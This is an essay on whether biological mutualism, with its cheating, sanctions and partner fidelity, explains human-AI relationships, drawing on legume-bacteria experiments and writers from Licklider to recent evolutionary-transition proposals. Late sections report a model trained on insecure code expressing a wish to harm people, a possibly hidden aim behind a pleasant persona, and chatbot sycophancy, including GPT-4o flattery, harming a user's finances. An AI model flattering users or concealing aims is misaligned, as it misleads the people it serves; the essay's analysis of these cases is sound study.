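# Where the comparison between biological mutualism and human-AI relationships breaks down

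## What is a mutualism, and what keeps partners from cheating?

In biology, a mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each raises the other's fitness, meaning its success in leaving descendants. Bees carry pollen and feed on nectar. Soil fungi supply phosphorus to the roots of most land plants and receive carbon in return, an exchange more than 400 million years old. Mutualisms are widespread, even though natural selection would seem to favour partners that take without giving. Much of the biology of mutualism tries to explain why these partnerships last. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied the word to the relationship between people and AI systems. Whether it fits depends on the mechanisms that keep biological partners useful to each other, and on whether anything has the same effect when one partner is software.

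### The terms, and why a pair of species can change category

Symbiosis is a broader term than mutualism and covers any close, lasting association between different species, whether helpful or harmful. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, go back to Anton de Bary's nineteenth-century definition, "the living together of unlike organisms". Both partners gain in a mutualism, while in parasitism one gains at the other's expense. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, give the example of *Wolbachia*, a symbiotic bacterium that lives in many insects and passes from mother to young. It often harms one sex, for instance by killing male embryos.

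Fitness, the number of descendants or copies left, is different from welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one living it. Chickens outnumber every other bird species because people breed them, but their numbers are not evidence that a battery hen lives well.

A cheater is a partner that takes the benefits of a mutualism and gives little or nothing back. The word doesn't imply intention, since even bacteria can be cheaters. Some biologists prefer a stricter definition, in which cheating must both raise the cheater's fitness above average and lower its partner's. Under that definition, a bacterium that gives nothing because of a broken gene, and gains nothing from the defect, is a bad partner but not a cheater.

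To tell a mutualism from a parasitism, a biologist has to compare how each partner does with and without the other, and the result can depend on conditions such as light. The single-celled pond organism *Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae inside it that supply sugar in return for nitrogen. Sørensen and colleagues review experiments that grew the two separately. In the dark, *Paramecium* grows faster without the algae, but in bright light it does much better with them. The algae grow faster alone at every light level. The reviewers conclude that this relationship, one of the best-studied mutualisms among microbes, is really exploitation of the algae by the host.

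Gerardo and Hurst describe a similar switch in microbes that protect their hosts from disease, which are helpful when the disease is present and a burden otherwise. They also warn about experiments that remove a microbe to measure its benefit. A host that has long lived with a microbe may have adapted to its presence and so may suffer without it, even if the microbe never helped, which makes dependence weak evidence of benefit.

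Relationships also shift between parasitism and mutualism over evolutionary time. Sørensen and colleagues report that an earlier team reconstructed the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts, of which 32 seem to have begun as parasites and only 9 as mutualists. Boza, Kun and colleagues (2012) note in *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles* that steady cheating by one side can also turn a mutualism into parasitism, and that field workers have seen this between ants and the plants that house them.

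### Why mutual benefit is not enough

Darwin recognised that natural selection could not favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another (Sachs, Mueller and colleagues 2004, *The evolution of cooperation*). For selection to favour helping, it must also benefit the helper. Both partners gain from a mutualism, but that alone does not guarantee that each gains by helping, as a small table shows.

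Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the partner's by 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists the symbiont's gain first and the host's second.

| | Host helps | Host gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbiont helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Symbiont gives nothing** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A symbiont gets 2 by helping a host that helps it, and 3 by giving that host nothing. With a host that gives nothing, it gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. The cheater is 1 unit ahead in both columns because it keeps the unit that a helper gives up. It therefore leaves more offspring than the helpful members of its own species, and the next generation contains more cheaters. Hosts increasingly meet partners that return nothing, and a host that helps such a partner loses 1. Hosts that stop giving do better, so the pair ends up in the bottom right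 corner, where both get 0. Both would get 2 if they helped each other, but no individual gains by going back to helping on its own.

Partners in a mutualism face a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cheater competes with its own kind. A bacterium in a root, for example, has to outdo only the other bacteria, not the plant. When many strains share one host, the problem worsens into a tragedy of the commons, because all the strains bear the harm that a cheater does to the host, while the cheater keeps everything it saves by not helping.

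The usual explanations of cooperation within a species do little to explain mutualism. Kin selection, in which an organism spreads its own genes by helping relatives, cannot work between species. Sørensen and colleagues point out that tit for tat, the strategy of returning help for help, requires partners to remember past dealings and recognise individuals. Even partners that do adjust to each other can end up giving nothing. Boza and colleagues simulated individuals that make an opening offer and then give in proportion to what they gained in the last round. The only pair of strategies that were best replies to each other was for both sides to invest nothing. Investments could rise for a time, but then they crashed. Mutualism lasted in the simulated community only where there was enough variety for individuals to be at different points in this cycle of growth and collapse.

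Helping spreads when the benefits a helper receives because it helped are greater than what it gives up. Biologists have found four main ways this can happen.

### Four things that can make helping pay

The simplest way to prevent cheating is for the giver to lose nothing by helping. An organism does something for its own sake, and another uses the result, which biologists call a by-product benefit. For example, one species may feed on another's waste. In some root fungi, nutrients may leak out of the fungal threads into the fluid between the plant's cells. The giver gains nothing by withholding what it would discard anyway, so the table does not apply. This holds only while the giver has no better use for what it gives, which can change with conditions.

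Partner fidelity feedback is the return that a helper gets automatically because it stays with the partner it has helped. For example, a symbiont that feeds its host helps it grow, and the bigger host then has more to give the symbiont or its offspring, which still live with it. If this later return were worth 1.5 units in the table, the helper would end with 3.5 and the cheater with 3, without anyone having to detect the cheater. The association must last long enough for the return to arrive, though fairly short associations may be enough according to *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (2022), a mathematical model. The return must also reach the helper and not its rivals. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (2015) argues more generally that when cheaters and helpers have equal access to the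 same generous partner, cheaters can always come out ahead, and cooperation then persists only if the community is divided into groups that differ enough in their share of helpers.

Vertical transmission, the passing of a symbiont from parent to offspring, is the extreme case of aligned interests. If a bacterium can reach the next generation only inside its host's eggs, its lineage ends when the host fails to reproduce. Gerardo and Hurst regard this as the condition most favourable to mutualism. However, complete alignment requires that the symbiont travel only with the host's young and reproduce in step with the host, and even in heritable partnerships each side may exploit the other a little. Mutualism can also be stable without vertical transmission. For example, bobtail squid have a stable mutualism with light-producing bacteria that they pick up from the sea each generation, which biologists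 call horizontal transmission.

Partner choice means picking better partners over worse ones. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, but sometimes cheats by biting healthy skin. Its clients can go elsewhere, and a cheater without clients gets 0, whatever payoff the table lists for cheating. According to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017), choice works so well here because the client has met the cleaner before and will meet it again, so it has good information about the service. Partner choice requires alternatives and accurate information before the commitment, and it fails if a bad partner can give the signals of a good one.

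Sanctions act later, when the host cuts the resources or reproduction of a partner that cheats. In the table, a host that halves the cheater's 3 leaves it with 1.5, less than the helper's 2. Yucca plants depend on moths that pollinate their flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae then eat some of the seeds. The plant cannot stop a moth from laying eggs, but it can drop flowers that contain too many, which kills the larvae. To sanction a partner, a host must be able to monitor what it receives and control something the partner needs to reproduce. Cutting the partner off must also benefit the host itself, for instance by saving resources, or selection will not maintain the behavior.

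Some biologists count sanctions as a kind of partner choice. Westhoek and colleagues separate the two by timing, with partner choice happening before the relationship begins and sanctions once it is under way. The difference matters a good deal in the case biologists have studied most closely.

### Legumes and their bacteria

Legumes such as peas, beans and clover house soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas, which plants cannot use, into ammonia, which they can, and the plant supplies carbon in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise use to divide. Seeds do not carry the bacteria, and one plant usually houses several strains at once. These conditions are close to those of a tragedy of the commons, because a strain could fix little nitrogen and still use the carbon the plant supplies.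 Strains that fix little or nothing are common in some soils, but they have not taken over.

Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested one answer in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2003. Natural strains differ in more than how much nitrogen they fix, so the team used a single strain and nearly stopped it from fixing any. They replaced the air around some soybean roots with a mixture of four-fifths argon and one-fifth oxygen, which left about 0.03 per cent nitrogen. The team estimated that this reduced fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system, and to single nodules, each paired with a nodule of equal size in ordinary air on the same plant.

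The idle bacteria multiplied less than the fixing ones, although they should have multiplied more if the plants had treated all nodules alike, since they didn't have to use energy fixing nitrogen. At every scale, fixing bacteria reached larger numbers, and the reproductive success of the idle ones fell by about half. About twice as many bacteria escaped into the surrounding sand or water in the fixing treatment, and bacteria that had been fixing also survived better over five months in sand. Within 48 hours the idle nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and held less of it, which suggests that the plant limits idle bacteria by restricting their oxygen. Nitrogen starvation seems unlikely to explain the difference, because by the team's calculation even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let the idle bacteria quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule test.

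Kiers (2006) set nitrogen fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 per cent of potential. Bacterial fitness rose with the fixation rate, so the plant's sanctions appear to be graded. They were also harsher when the plant had an external source of nitrate, which makes sense because a plant with another source has less need for a poor one.

Argon is an artificial way to create cheating. Westhoek and colleagues made a more natural cheater by disabling one gene that rhizobia need for fixation, then gave peas the mutant and its parent in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The fixing strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly (a slope of 0.99, where 1 means no discrimination), so the peas did not select between the strains at entry. Three weeks later, the mutant's nodules had less than half the area of the fixing ones. Peas can't select for fixation at entry because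 it starts only once the bacteria are inside. A barrier against one mutant would also fail against the next, and bacteria evolve faster than peas, whereas a response to the nitrogen delivered works whichever gene is broken.

How a pea plant treats a strain of nodule bacteria depends on how much nitrogen its other strains fix. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) used strains that fixed about 67 and 43 per cent as much nitrogen as a normal strain. Nodules of the 67 per cent strain stayed smaller when the plant also housed the normal strain, but not when it housed the 43 per cent strain instead. The plant makes this comparison across its whole root system. When the normal and 43 per cent strains were in separate pots, each on half of one plant's roots, the 43 per cent strain did as badly as when the two were mixed.

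The same experiments showed that sanctions weaken as poor partners become more common. The poorer strain's nodules grew bigger as its share of the nodules rose, and they approached the size of the good strain's when the poorer strain held most of the nodules. A plant short of nitrogen cannot cut off most of its suppliers. Underwood and Poole think this may be why sanctions have not eliminated poor partners from wild soils.

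A poor strain might also escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a better one. Mixed nodules are common in lupines in the field, according to *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (2007), a conference abstract. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that pea plants supply or starve each nodule as a unit. A shared nodule got less than a good one, but the plant did not single out the non-fixing strain inside it, and that strain had more cells that could still reproduce than the fixing strain did. In another legume, *Mimosa pudica*, Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017) found that shared nodules held about 80 times as many fixers as non-fixers after 35 days, as reported in *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*.

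It is less settled whether a starved nodule sends fewer bacteria into the next generation. In peas, the cells that fix nitrogen leave no descendants, and only the undifferentiated ones can return to the soil. Underwood and colleagues counted the undifferentiated cells after 28 days and found no fewer in sanctioned nodules, though those of the intermediate strain were smaller, as starving bacteria are. Earlier work from the same laboratory had found that the numbers collapsed by day 56. Lepetit and Brouquisse (2023), in *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, cite soybean and *Medicago* studies in which non-fixing mutants did not necessarily reproduce any less. Evidence on the other side comes from a selection experiment by Batstone and colleagues on barrel medick, a relative of alfalfa. *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment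 shows* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2020) reports that the more beneficial of the starting strains quickly rose in frequency on all five plant lines, including the less choosy ones.

Legumes give less to nodules that supply less nitrogen. How much this reduces the bacteria's number of offspring depends on the species and on when researchers count them.

Researchers also disagree about whether "sanction" is the right word. Pierce, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?*, argued that the published data on legumes and yuccas fit ordinary feedback, and that a special mechanism for punishment would be unlikely to evolve from scratch. On this view, as a University of Toronto biologist put it in the Harvard Gazette (2010), the plant treats a cheater "like any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil". Underwood and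 Poole doubt one version of this explanation, in which an active nodule draws more carbon just because it burns more. If that were so, a strain that burned carbon on its own multiplication would draw plenty too. The disagreement matters little for the bacteria, because those that deliver nothing get less either way. It matters more for other mutualisms, which may not need a policing mechanism if ordinary feedback is enough to limit cheating.

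### A partnership without policing

Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, took that possibility seriously and simulated a plant and a root fungus with no choice of partner and no sanctions. In each time step the masses of the plant, X, and the fungus, Y, change like this:

X′ = X + min(αX + εY, (1 − γ)X)

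Y′ = Y + min((1 − ε)Y, βY + γX)

The plant gathers carbon equal to its own mass, but phosphorus only at the lower efficiency α. The fungus gathers phosphorus well, and carbon at efficiency β. The plant gives the fungus a fraction γ of its carbon and receives a fraction ε of the fungus's phosphorus. Each then grows by the amount of whichever resource it has less of. A lifetime is ten of these steps, and each partner's fitness is its mass at the end.

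A numerical example shows why cheating can fail here. If both efficiencies are 10 per cent and both partners start at mass 1, each ends at about 2.6 without trade, but at about 80 if each gives 45 per cent. If the fungus cheats by giving only 35 per cent, it keeps phosphorus that it cannot use, because carbon limits its growth. The plant grows more slowly and sends less carbon, so the fungus ends at about 60, losing a quarter of its fitness.

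The payoff table could not have produced this result, because it reduced the helper's payoff for every act of help. Grasso and colleagues object to the same assumption in several well-known models. Giving something away lowers the giver's fitness only if the giver might have run short of it.

The two fractions evolved under 231 combinations of α and β. In 66 per cent of the combinations, the trade had a stable equilibrium in mutualism. In another 8 per cent it moved back and forth between mutualism and parasitism, and in 25 per cent there was no stable trade. Many runs that ended in mutualism had passed through parasitism on the way. The outcome depended on how much the partners needed each other. A stable mutualism always existed where both efficiencies were 75 per cent or lower, though not every starting point led to it, and none existed where either efficiency reached 95 per cent. In some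 runs, the two populations evolved to take from each other until one or both died out, because each individual gained on its rivals by damaging its partner.

The simulated partners are more tightly bound than most real ones. Each plant is paired with a single fungus for ten rounds, and neither can leave. Grasso and colleagues expect that having several partners at once might weaken the result, and that being able to leave harmful partners might have prevented some of the extinctions. They suggest that elaborate traits such as partner choice and sanctions accumulated after simpler exchanges had begun. This fits the legumes fairly well. Kiers and colleagues had argued that sanctions matter most where many strains share a host and move between unrelated hosts, which is also where the feedback from any one host is weakest. Two partners that cannot leave each other, and that each lack what the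 other has, probably don't need choice or sanctions.

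## Who compares people and AI to symbiotic partners, and how can the comparison be tested?

The American psychologist Licklider (1960) made the best-known early comparison between computers and symbiotic partners in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. The paper opens with the fig tree and the small wasp that is its only pollinator. The wasp's larvae live and feed inside the ovaries of the fig's flowers. When the young females leave to lay their own eggs, they carry pollen to other figs. Neither species can do without the other, because the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the larvae need the tree for food.

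Licklider took two ideas from biological symbiosis, that the partners are different in kind and that each needs the other. He used "symbiosis" for what a biologist would now call mutualism. A person using a tool did not qualify, because the person was the only organism and the tool was just there to help. An automated system whose operators did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate did not qualify either, because the people were helping the machine. Licklider himself said that no man-computer symbiosis existed yet by this standard.

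Licklider based his case for a partnership between people and computers on a log of his own working hours from 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each defined its measurements differently. He spent hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. A computer could do the calculating, while people set the goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results. The log covered only one person, and Licklider admitted that it might not be typical.

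Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, but expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. He guessed that the partnership would take five years to develop and be used for fifteen, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. By contrast, the mutualism between figs and their wasps has lasted tens of millions of years.

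"Man-Computer Symbiosis", J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper, uses the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it as its example of symbiosis. It does not discuss what keeps either partner from taking the benefits and giving nothing back. Licklider had no need to discuss this, because a computer of 1960 was not going to cheat in that way. He also named no benefit to the computer. Both of his aims for the partnership were to help people, first in formulating problems and second in making decisions that cannot wait.

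### From two partners to one individual

Some recent writers expect a much closer union between people and AI. They start from the major evolutionary transitions described by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells evolved into animals made of many cells. The complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, began as a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium.

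Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, adds AI to the list in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. His argument rests on symbiogenesis, the merging of small replicators into bigger ones. Harvard's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) quotes him on an experiment about how self-copying entities can arise from a random start. According to Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), the abstract of one of his lectures, the digital life in his team's experiments evolved through such mergers rather than by the usual random mutation and selection. He applies the same idea to industrial history. In his account, coal brought a symbiosis between people and heat engines, electricity added another layer, and AI now adds machines that can model the world in ways that only brains could before.

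Agüera y Arcas gives three marks of a major transition: units that used to replicate independently can now replicate only together, they divide the labour, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. People and AI arguably show the last two. The first is missing, since neither steam engines nor language models replicated on their own before people took them up, and people can still have children without either. He points out that mass death would follow if all electronics failed. That is probably true of a modern city, but needing something to survive is different from reproducing jointly with it. He also describes AI models as distillations of human collective intelligence, which makes it hard to say who the second partner is. The experiments are evidence about things that copy themselves, and applying them to things that people manufacture would take much more argument.

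In a September 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest more cautiously that people and AI could become so interdependent that natural selection would act on the combination as a whole. Bownds (2025) reprinted the opening of the piece in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. The AI they imagine is spread across the world and does not copy itself. It would hold information and coordinate what people do, while people would supply the bodies, energy and reproduction. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says more bluntly that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

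The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI systems already influence which partners people meet, which careers open to them and what education they get. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and living without it may become harder. But influence and dependence are both common where no new individual forms. Language has shaped human evolution for a very long time, yet it is still something people use and does not reproduce separately from them.

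Rainey and Hochberg admit a limit to their comparison with the complex cell. The archaeon and the bacterium that merged to form it each came from a lineage that reproduced independently. AI comes from within human activity, which makes it more like agriculture or language than like a captured bacterium. Much of the biology of such mergers explains how the partners' reproductive interests became aligned. An AI system that doesn't reproduce has no such interests, so that part of the biology doesn't apply to it.

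Rainey addresses the difficulty in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He argues that a new individual could also begin with something a lineage produces within itself, and he sketches three ways this might happen with AI. His clearest biological example of an internal product becoming a separate lineage is transmissible cancer, although the resulting lineages are parasites. Tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now evolve as they pass between hosts.

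Rainey's claims about what will happen are also modest. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he wrote that such a union could be "readily envisaged". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his newer paper does not predict one. That paper sets conditions for recognising one. Human-AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination. A combination that met these conditions might still not be a single mind, and Shi (2026) asks what further organisation that would take in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*.

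### Mutualism as something to build

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, published in April 2026, Chakraborty keeps the partners separate. Chakraborty proposes replacing obedience, the ideal behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with "conditional mutualism under governance", and argues that obedience is a poor standard when instructions are incomplete or conflicting, and when one system serves many people at once. Under the proposal, people would rely on AI for such things as memory, prediction and physical help, while AI systems would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate.

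The word "conditional" is there because a mutualism can easily turn into exploitation. Governance is meant to prevent that through monitoring, staged release, audits and the ability to undo a deployment. Chakraborty says AI is not literally another species but claims a structural similarity: in both cases, coexistence is more likely to last if both sides gain, if neither can push all its burdens onto the other indefinitely, and if sanctions and exit are possible.

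Chakraborty then turns this into a mathematical model with an objective to maximise:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for the usefulness of each side to the other, R for reversibility, D for the AI's development within limits, and C for the risk of conflict. The Greek letters are weights. The formula has no term for obedience. The weights determine how much safety to give up for a little more usefulness, and they can't be derived from facts about biological mutualisms, such as those involving fungi or figs.

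In Chakraborty's simulations, governed mutualism scored high on coexistence, with almost no domination of one side by the other. Too little or too much governance led to worse results, including domination and the suppression of useful development. These results are weak evidence that governance stabilises anything in the real world, because the model already assumes that governance is stabilising. They do show what follows from that assumption, including that there can be too much governance.

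Biology gives some reason to care about sanctions and exit. But while a pea plant benefits from starving a root nodule that provides little nitrogen, an auditor doesn't automatically benefit from acting, so someone has to provide an incentive.

### Description, prediction and ideal

These writers use the comparison for different purposes. Some use it to describe what already happens. On the Node, a community website for developmental biologists, a molecular geneticist describes working with AI as a symbiosis like the one that produced the complex cell. Others use it to predict. The futurist John Smart finds it fortunate that in the history of life older networks do not disappear when faster ones emerge, but improve their symbiosis with them. Chakraborty treats mutualism as an ideal that people should try to bring about. Many texts combine these uses. Licklider both forecast and recommended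 symbiosis, and Rainey and Hochberg suggest a possible future while urging people to steer it so that humans keep their agency.

It's worth keeping the uses apart, because a disanalogy (a difference between the two cases) damages each in its own way.

A difference between biological symbiosis and human-AI relationships makes a description inaccurate only if it affects a claim made in the description. AI is not a species, so "symbiosis" is already a loose word for its relationship with people. The geneticist can accept this and still be right that the two sides contribute different things to the work. "Mutualism" is a stronger claim, and anyone who uses the word strictly has to explain what a model's fitness is.

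If the older partners in Smart's history survived because the newer ones could not reproduce without them, and AI systems turn out not to need people in that way, then the history gives no reason to expect that people will keep their place. People might still keep it, but the prediction would need different evidence.

An ideal is harder to refute, because showing that no one has achieved it doesn't show that it is wrong. If AI currently faces nothing like the sanctions that root bacteria face, Chakraborty can reply that institutions should therefore provide an equivalent. The ideal is open to challenge only if no institution could do so, or if the biological relationship is not worth copying.

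The second worry is serious. Agüera y Arcas discusses the anthropologist James C. Scott, who questioned whether farming was a mutualism at all. Farming allowed far more people to live, and in terms of fitness it was a success for both people and wheat, but Scott described devastating effects on individuals' health and freedom over most of the past ten thousand years. Hochberg's reassurance in the Max Planck release has the same weakness as judging farming by fitness alone. He says that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet gave rise to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That may well be true of the cell, but a person who might become one of the parts can learn very little from it about how good a part's life is.

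### Which differences matter?

People and AI differ from a plant and a fungus in many ways, most of which are irrelevant to the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' attempts to say which differences matter. It uses terms that originated with John Maynard Keynes and are compatible with the later work of the philosopher Mary Hesse. The known similarities between two cases are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one.

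Root bacteria and an AI model can both be in a lasting exchange with a partner, and this similarity belongs to the positive analogy. Bacteria divide by themselves while a company copies the model, a difference that belongs to the negative analogy. A bacterium that delivers no nitrogen tends to leave fewer descendants. Whether a model that serves people badly also becomes less common is an open question, so it belongs to the neutral analogy, and we would hope to learn the answer from the comparison.

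Counting similarities and differences will not settle whether the comparison holds. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would infer that line segments of the same length are too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

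Hesse therefore required that, in the familiar case, the known similarities be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and that nothing essential to that connection be known to be missing from the new case. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought that this analogy had to be abandoned once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The encyclopedia calls her requirement too strict, because what is essential depends on the inference. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, but the fact that a square encloses the most area for its perimeter among rectangles is still a good reason to guess that a cube encloses the most volume for its surface area among boxes.

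Paul Bartha's version allows for this. He asks first for a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. He then asks for some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A difference is critical only if it removes something that the connection relies on. For lessons from biology, his two conditions come down to three questions:

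1. What mechanism produced the biological result?
2. What feature does that mechanism need?
3. Does the AI case have that feature, or a substitute that does the same work?

A system can be used to study another that it looks nothing like. For example, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, which works because equations of the same form describe the water's flow and the stresses.

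A lesson that fails the test may still be true. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points. He also asked for an experiment to check the guess, which is a good approach when the third question has no clear answer.

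The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme for analogies can work. He holds instead that particular facts about the case justify each inference, as Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. The three questions are compatible with this view, since no conclusion follows from them without the facts of the case.

### The test applied to the fig and the wasp

Someone might argue from Licklider's example that the fig and the wasp have stayed useful to each other because neither can do without the other, and that people and AI will therefore stay useful to each other once they are equally dependent.

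The first question is inadequate because mutual need does not by itself prevent cheating. A wasp that brought no pollen would save effort, while all wasps would share the resulting shortage of figs. To prevent cheating, each partner's reproductive success has to depend on the service it provides. A tree that feeds wasps spreads its own pollen, because the young wasps carry pollen away from the fig that fed them. For wasps, the condition is met only if those that fail to pollinate lose some of their young, as a yucca moth does when it lays too many eggs in a flower.

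This mechanism needs partners that reproduce, offspring that inherit their parents' behaviour, and a link between the service given and the number of offspring. People and AI, as a pair, lack these features. A company decides how many copies of a model to run, and nobody's number of children depends on having treated a model well. Customers do pay for models that help them and drop those that don't, and the company runs more copies of what sells. This might have some of the same effect, if people can tell which models have helped them. But the argument would then be about customers and companies, so the fig tree would no longer be evidence for it.

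Licklider's own inference is much stronger. He argued that partners with different abilities can do together what neither could do alone. This works because each supplies what the other lacks, which requires only that their abilities differ. The abilities of people and computers did differ in 1960, so it didn't matter that computers have no offspring.

It matters whether people and machines remain good at different things. Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years", and to supply the hypotheses and judgement. Agüera y Arcas now sees AI systems becoming agents that can do any kind of information work. In a simulation by Grasso and colleagues, trade between a plant and a fungus was not stable when either could gather the other's resource almost as well as its own. If the same holds for people and AI, the partnership Licklider described becomes less secure as machines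 get better at the work he assigned to people.

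## What is the AI partner, and what counts as a benefit?

Licklider could compare the abilities of people and computers without saying exactly what the computer partner was. Anyone who calls a relationship mutualism has to identify the partners, because fitness belongs to something that leaves descendants or copies. Biologists can usually do this easily. A root bacterium divides, its daughters inherit its genes, and a strain that does well becomes more common. When a person uses a chatbot, at least five things could be the other partner: the model's weights, the copy running at that moment, the family of models it comes from, the persona it presents, and the company that sells access to it.

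### Five candidates

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. They are the closest thing an AI system has to a genome, but computers copy them exactly, whereas bacteria vary partly because of errors in copying their DNA. Weights differ because someone has trained them differently. The company that owns them decides how many copies run, unless it has published them, in which case anyone with the hardware can run their own.

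Fixing nitrogen uses up a bacterium's energy, but a model's weights are unchanged even after a million good answers. The model therefore lacks the usual reason to cheat, which is to save its own resources. Low-effort answers save electricity, and the savings go to whoever pays the bill. Bad answers can still become common, but usually because training or sales reward them.

A running copy is the model's weights running in one conversation. It differs from other copies in the text it processes, such as the user's questions and any saved notes about that user. The number of copies depends largely on demand. The running copy does all the helping, uses computing time that somebody else pays for, and leaves nothing behind unless someone saves the text. It resembles the nitrogen-fixing cells of a pea nodule, which leave no descendants but can help their relatives reproduce. A running copy's work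 may likewise affect how often a company runs the same weights, but then the copy is more like a part of the partner than the partner itself.

A model family is a line of versions with something like descent. Engineers often reuse one version's data, code and design in the next, and sometimes train the new version on the old one's answers. But they choose what to change, and they can borrow from a rival's family as easily as from their own. A company continues a family if it expects the next version to sell. Helping people does the family little harm, though a version that is very expensive to run may have few successors like it.

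The persona is the character that a user seems to be talking to. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. Later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. One set of weights can therefore produce many personas, and a persona can move to other weights if someone copies the text that evokes it. Personas vary in name, manner and professed beliefs. They spread when users save and share them, and some models take on a given character more easily than others. A persona also loses nothing by helping a user.

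Training one trait of a persona also seems to change others. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. This wider effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it no longer suggested a bad character. A developer who rewards one behaviour may therefore be selecting a character that has many others. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network behind the Assistant has aims of its own. If it does, a pleasant persona is poor evidence of what the partner is like.

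The company is the only candidate that clearly bears a cost, since it pays for the chips and electricity used to produce every answer. It also clearly benefits, by earning revenue. But companies don't reproduce in any regular way. They grow, and competitors copy their methods. A company also consists of people, so if it is the partner, the "human-AI mutualism" is really trade between two groups of people, which economics would explain better than biology.

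### One flattering reply

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a poor business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. She is delighted, talks to it more often and keeps her subscription, and within a year she loses her savings on the business.

The running copy gained nothing, since it ended that evening. It has no fitness to raise, so neither "mutualism" nor "parasitism" applies to it. The weights benefited if delighted customers lead the company to run more copies. Because she is worse off, her relationship with the weights then looks parasitic. The effect on the model family depends on how the company trains the next version. If it trains on users' approval, that version will probably flatter more. If the flattery becomes an embarrassment, the company may train it out, and the family then does better by losing the trait. The persona benefited if she named it, saved its instructions and carried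 them over to another model. The company sold her a bad product, which can be described without a biological term.

Something close to this happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in Fortune that one version drew criticism for agreeableness bordering on sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days, after a user campaign that the researcher Adele Lopez describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). It then set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, by which time 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. If the model's manner helped extend its availability by those six months, then flattery raised the fitness of the weights only temporarily.

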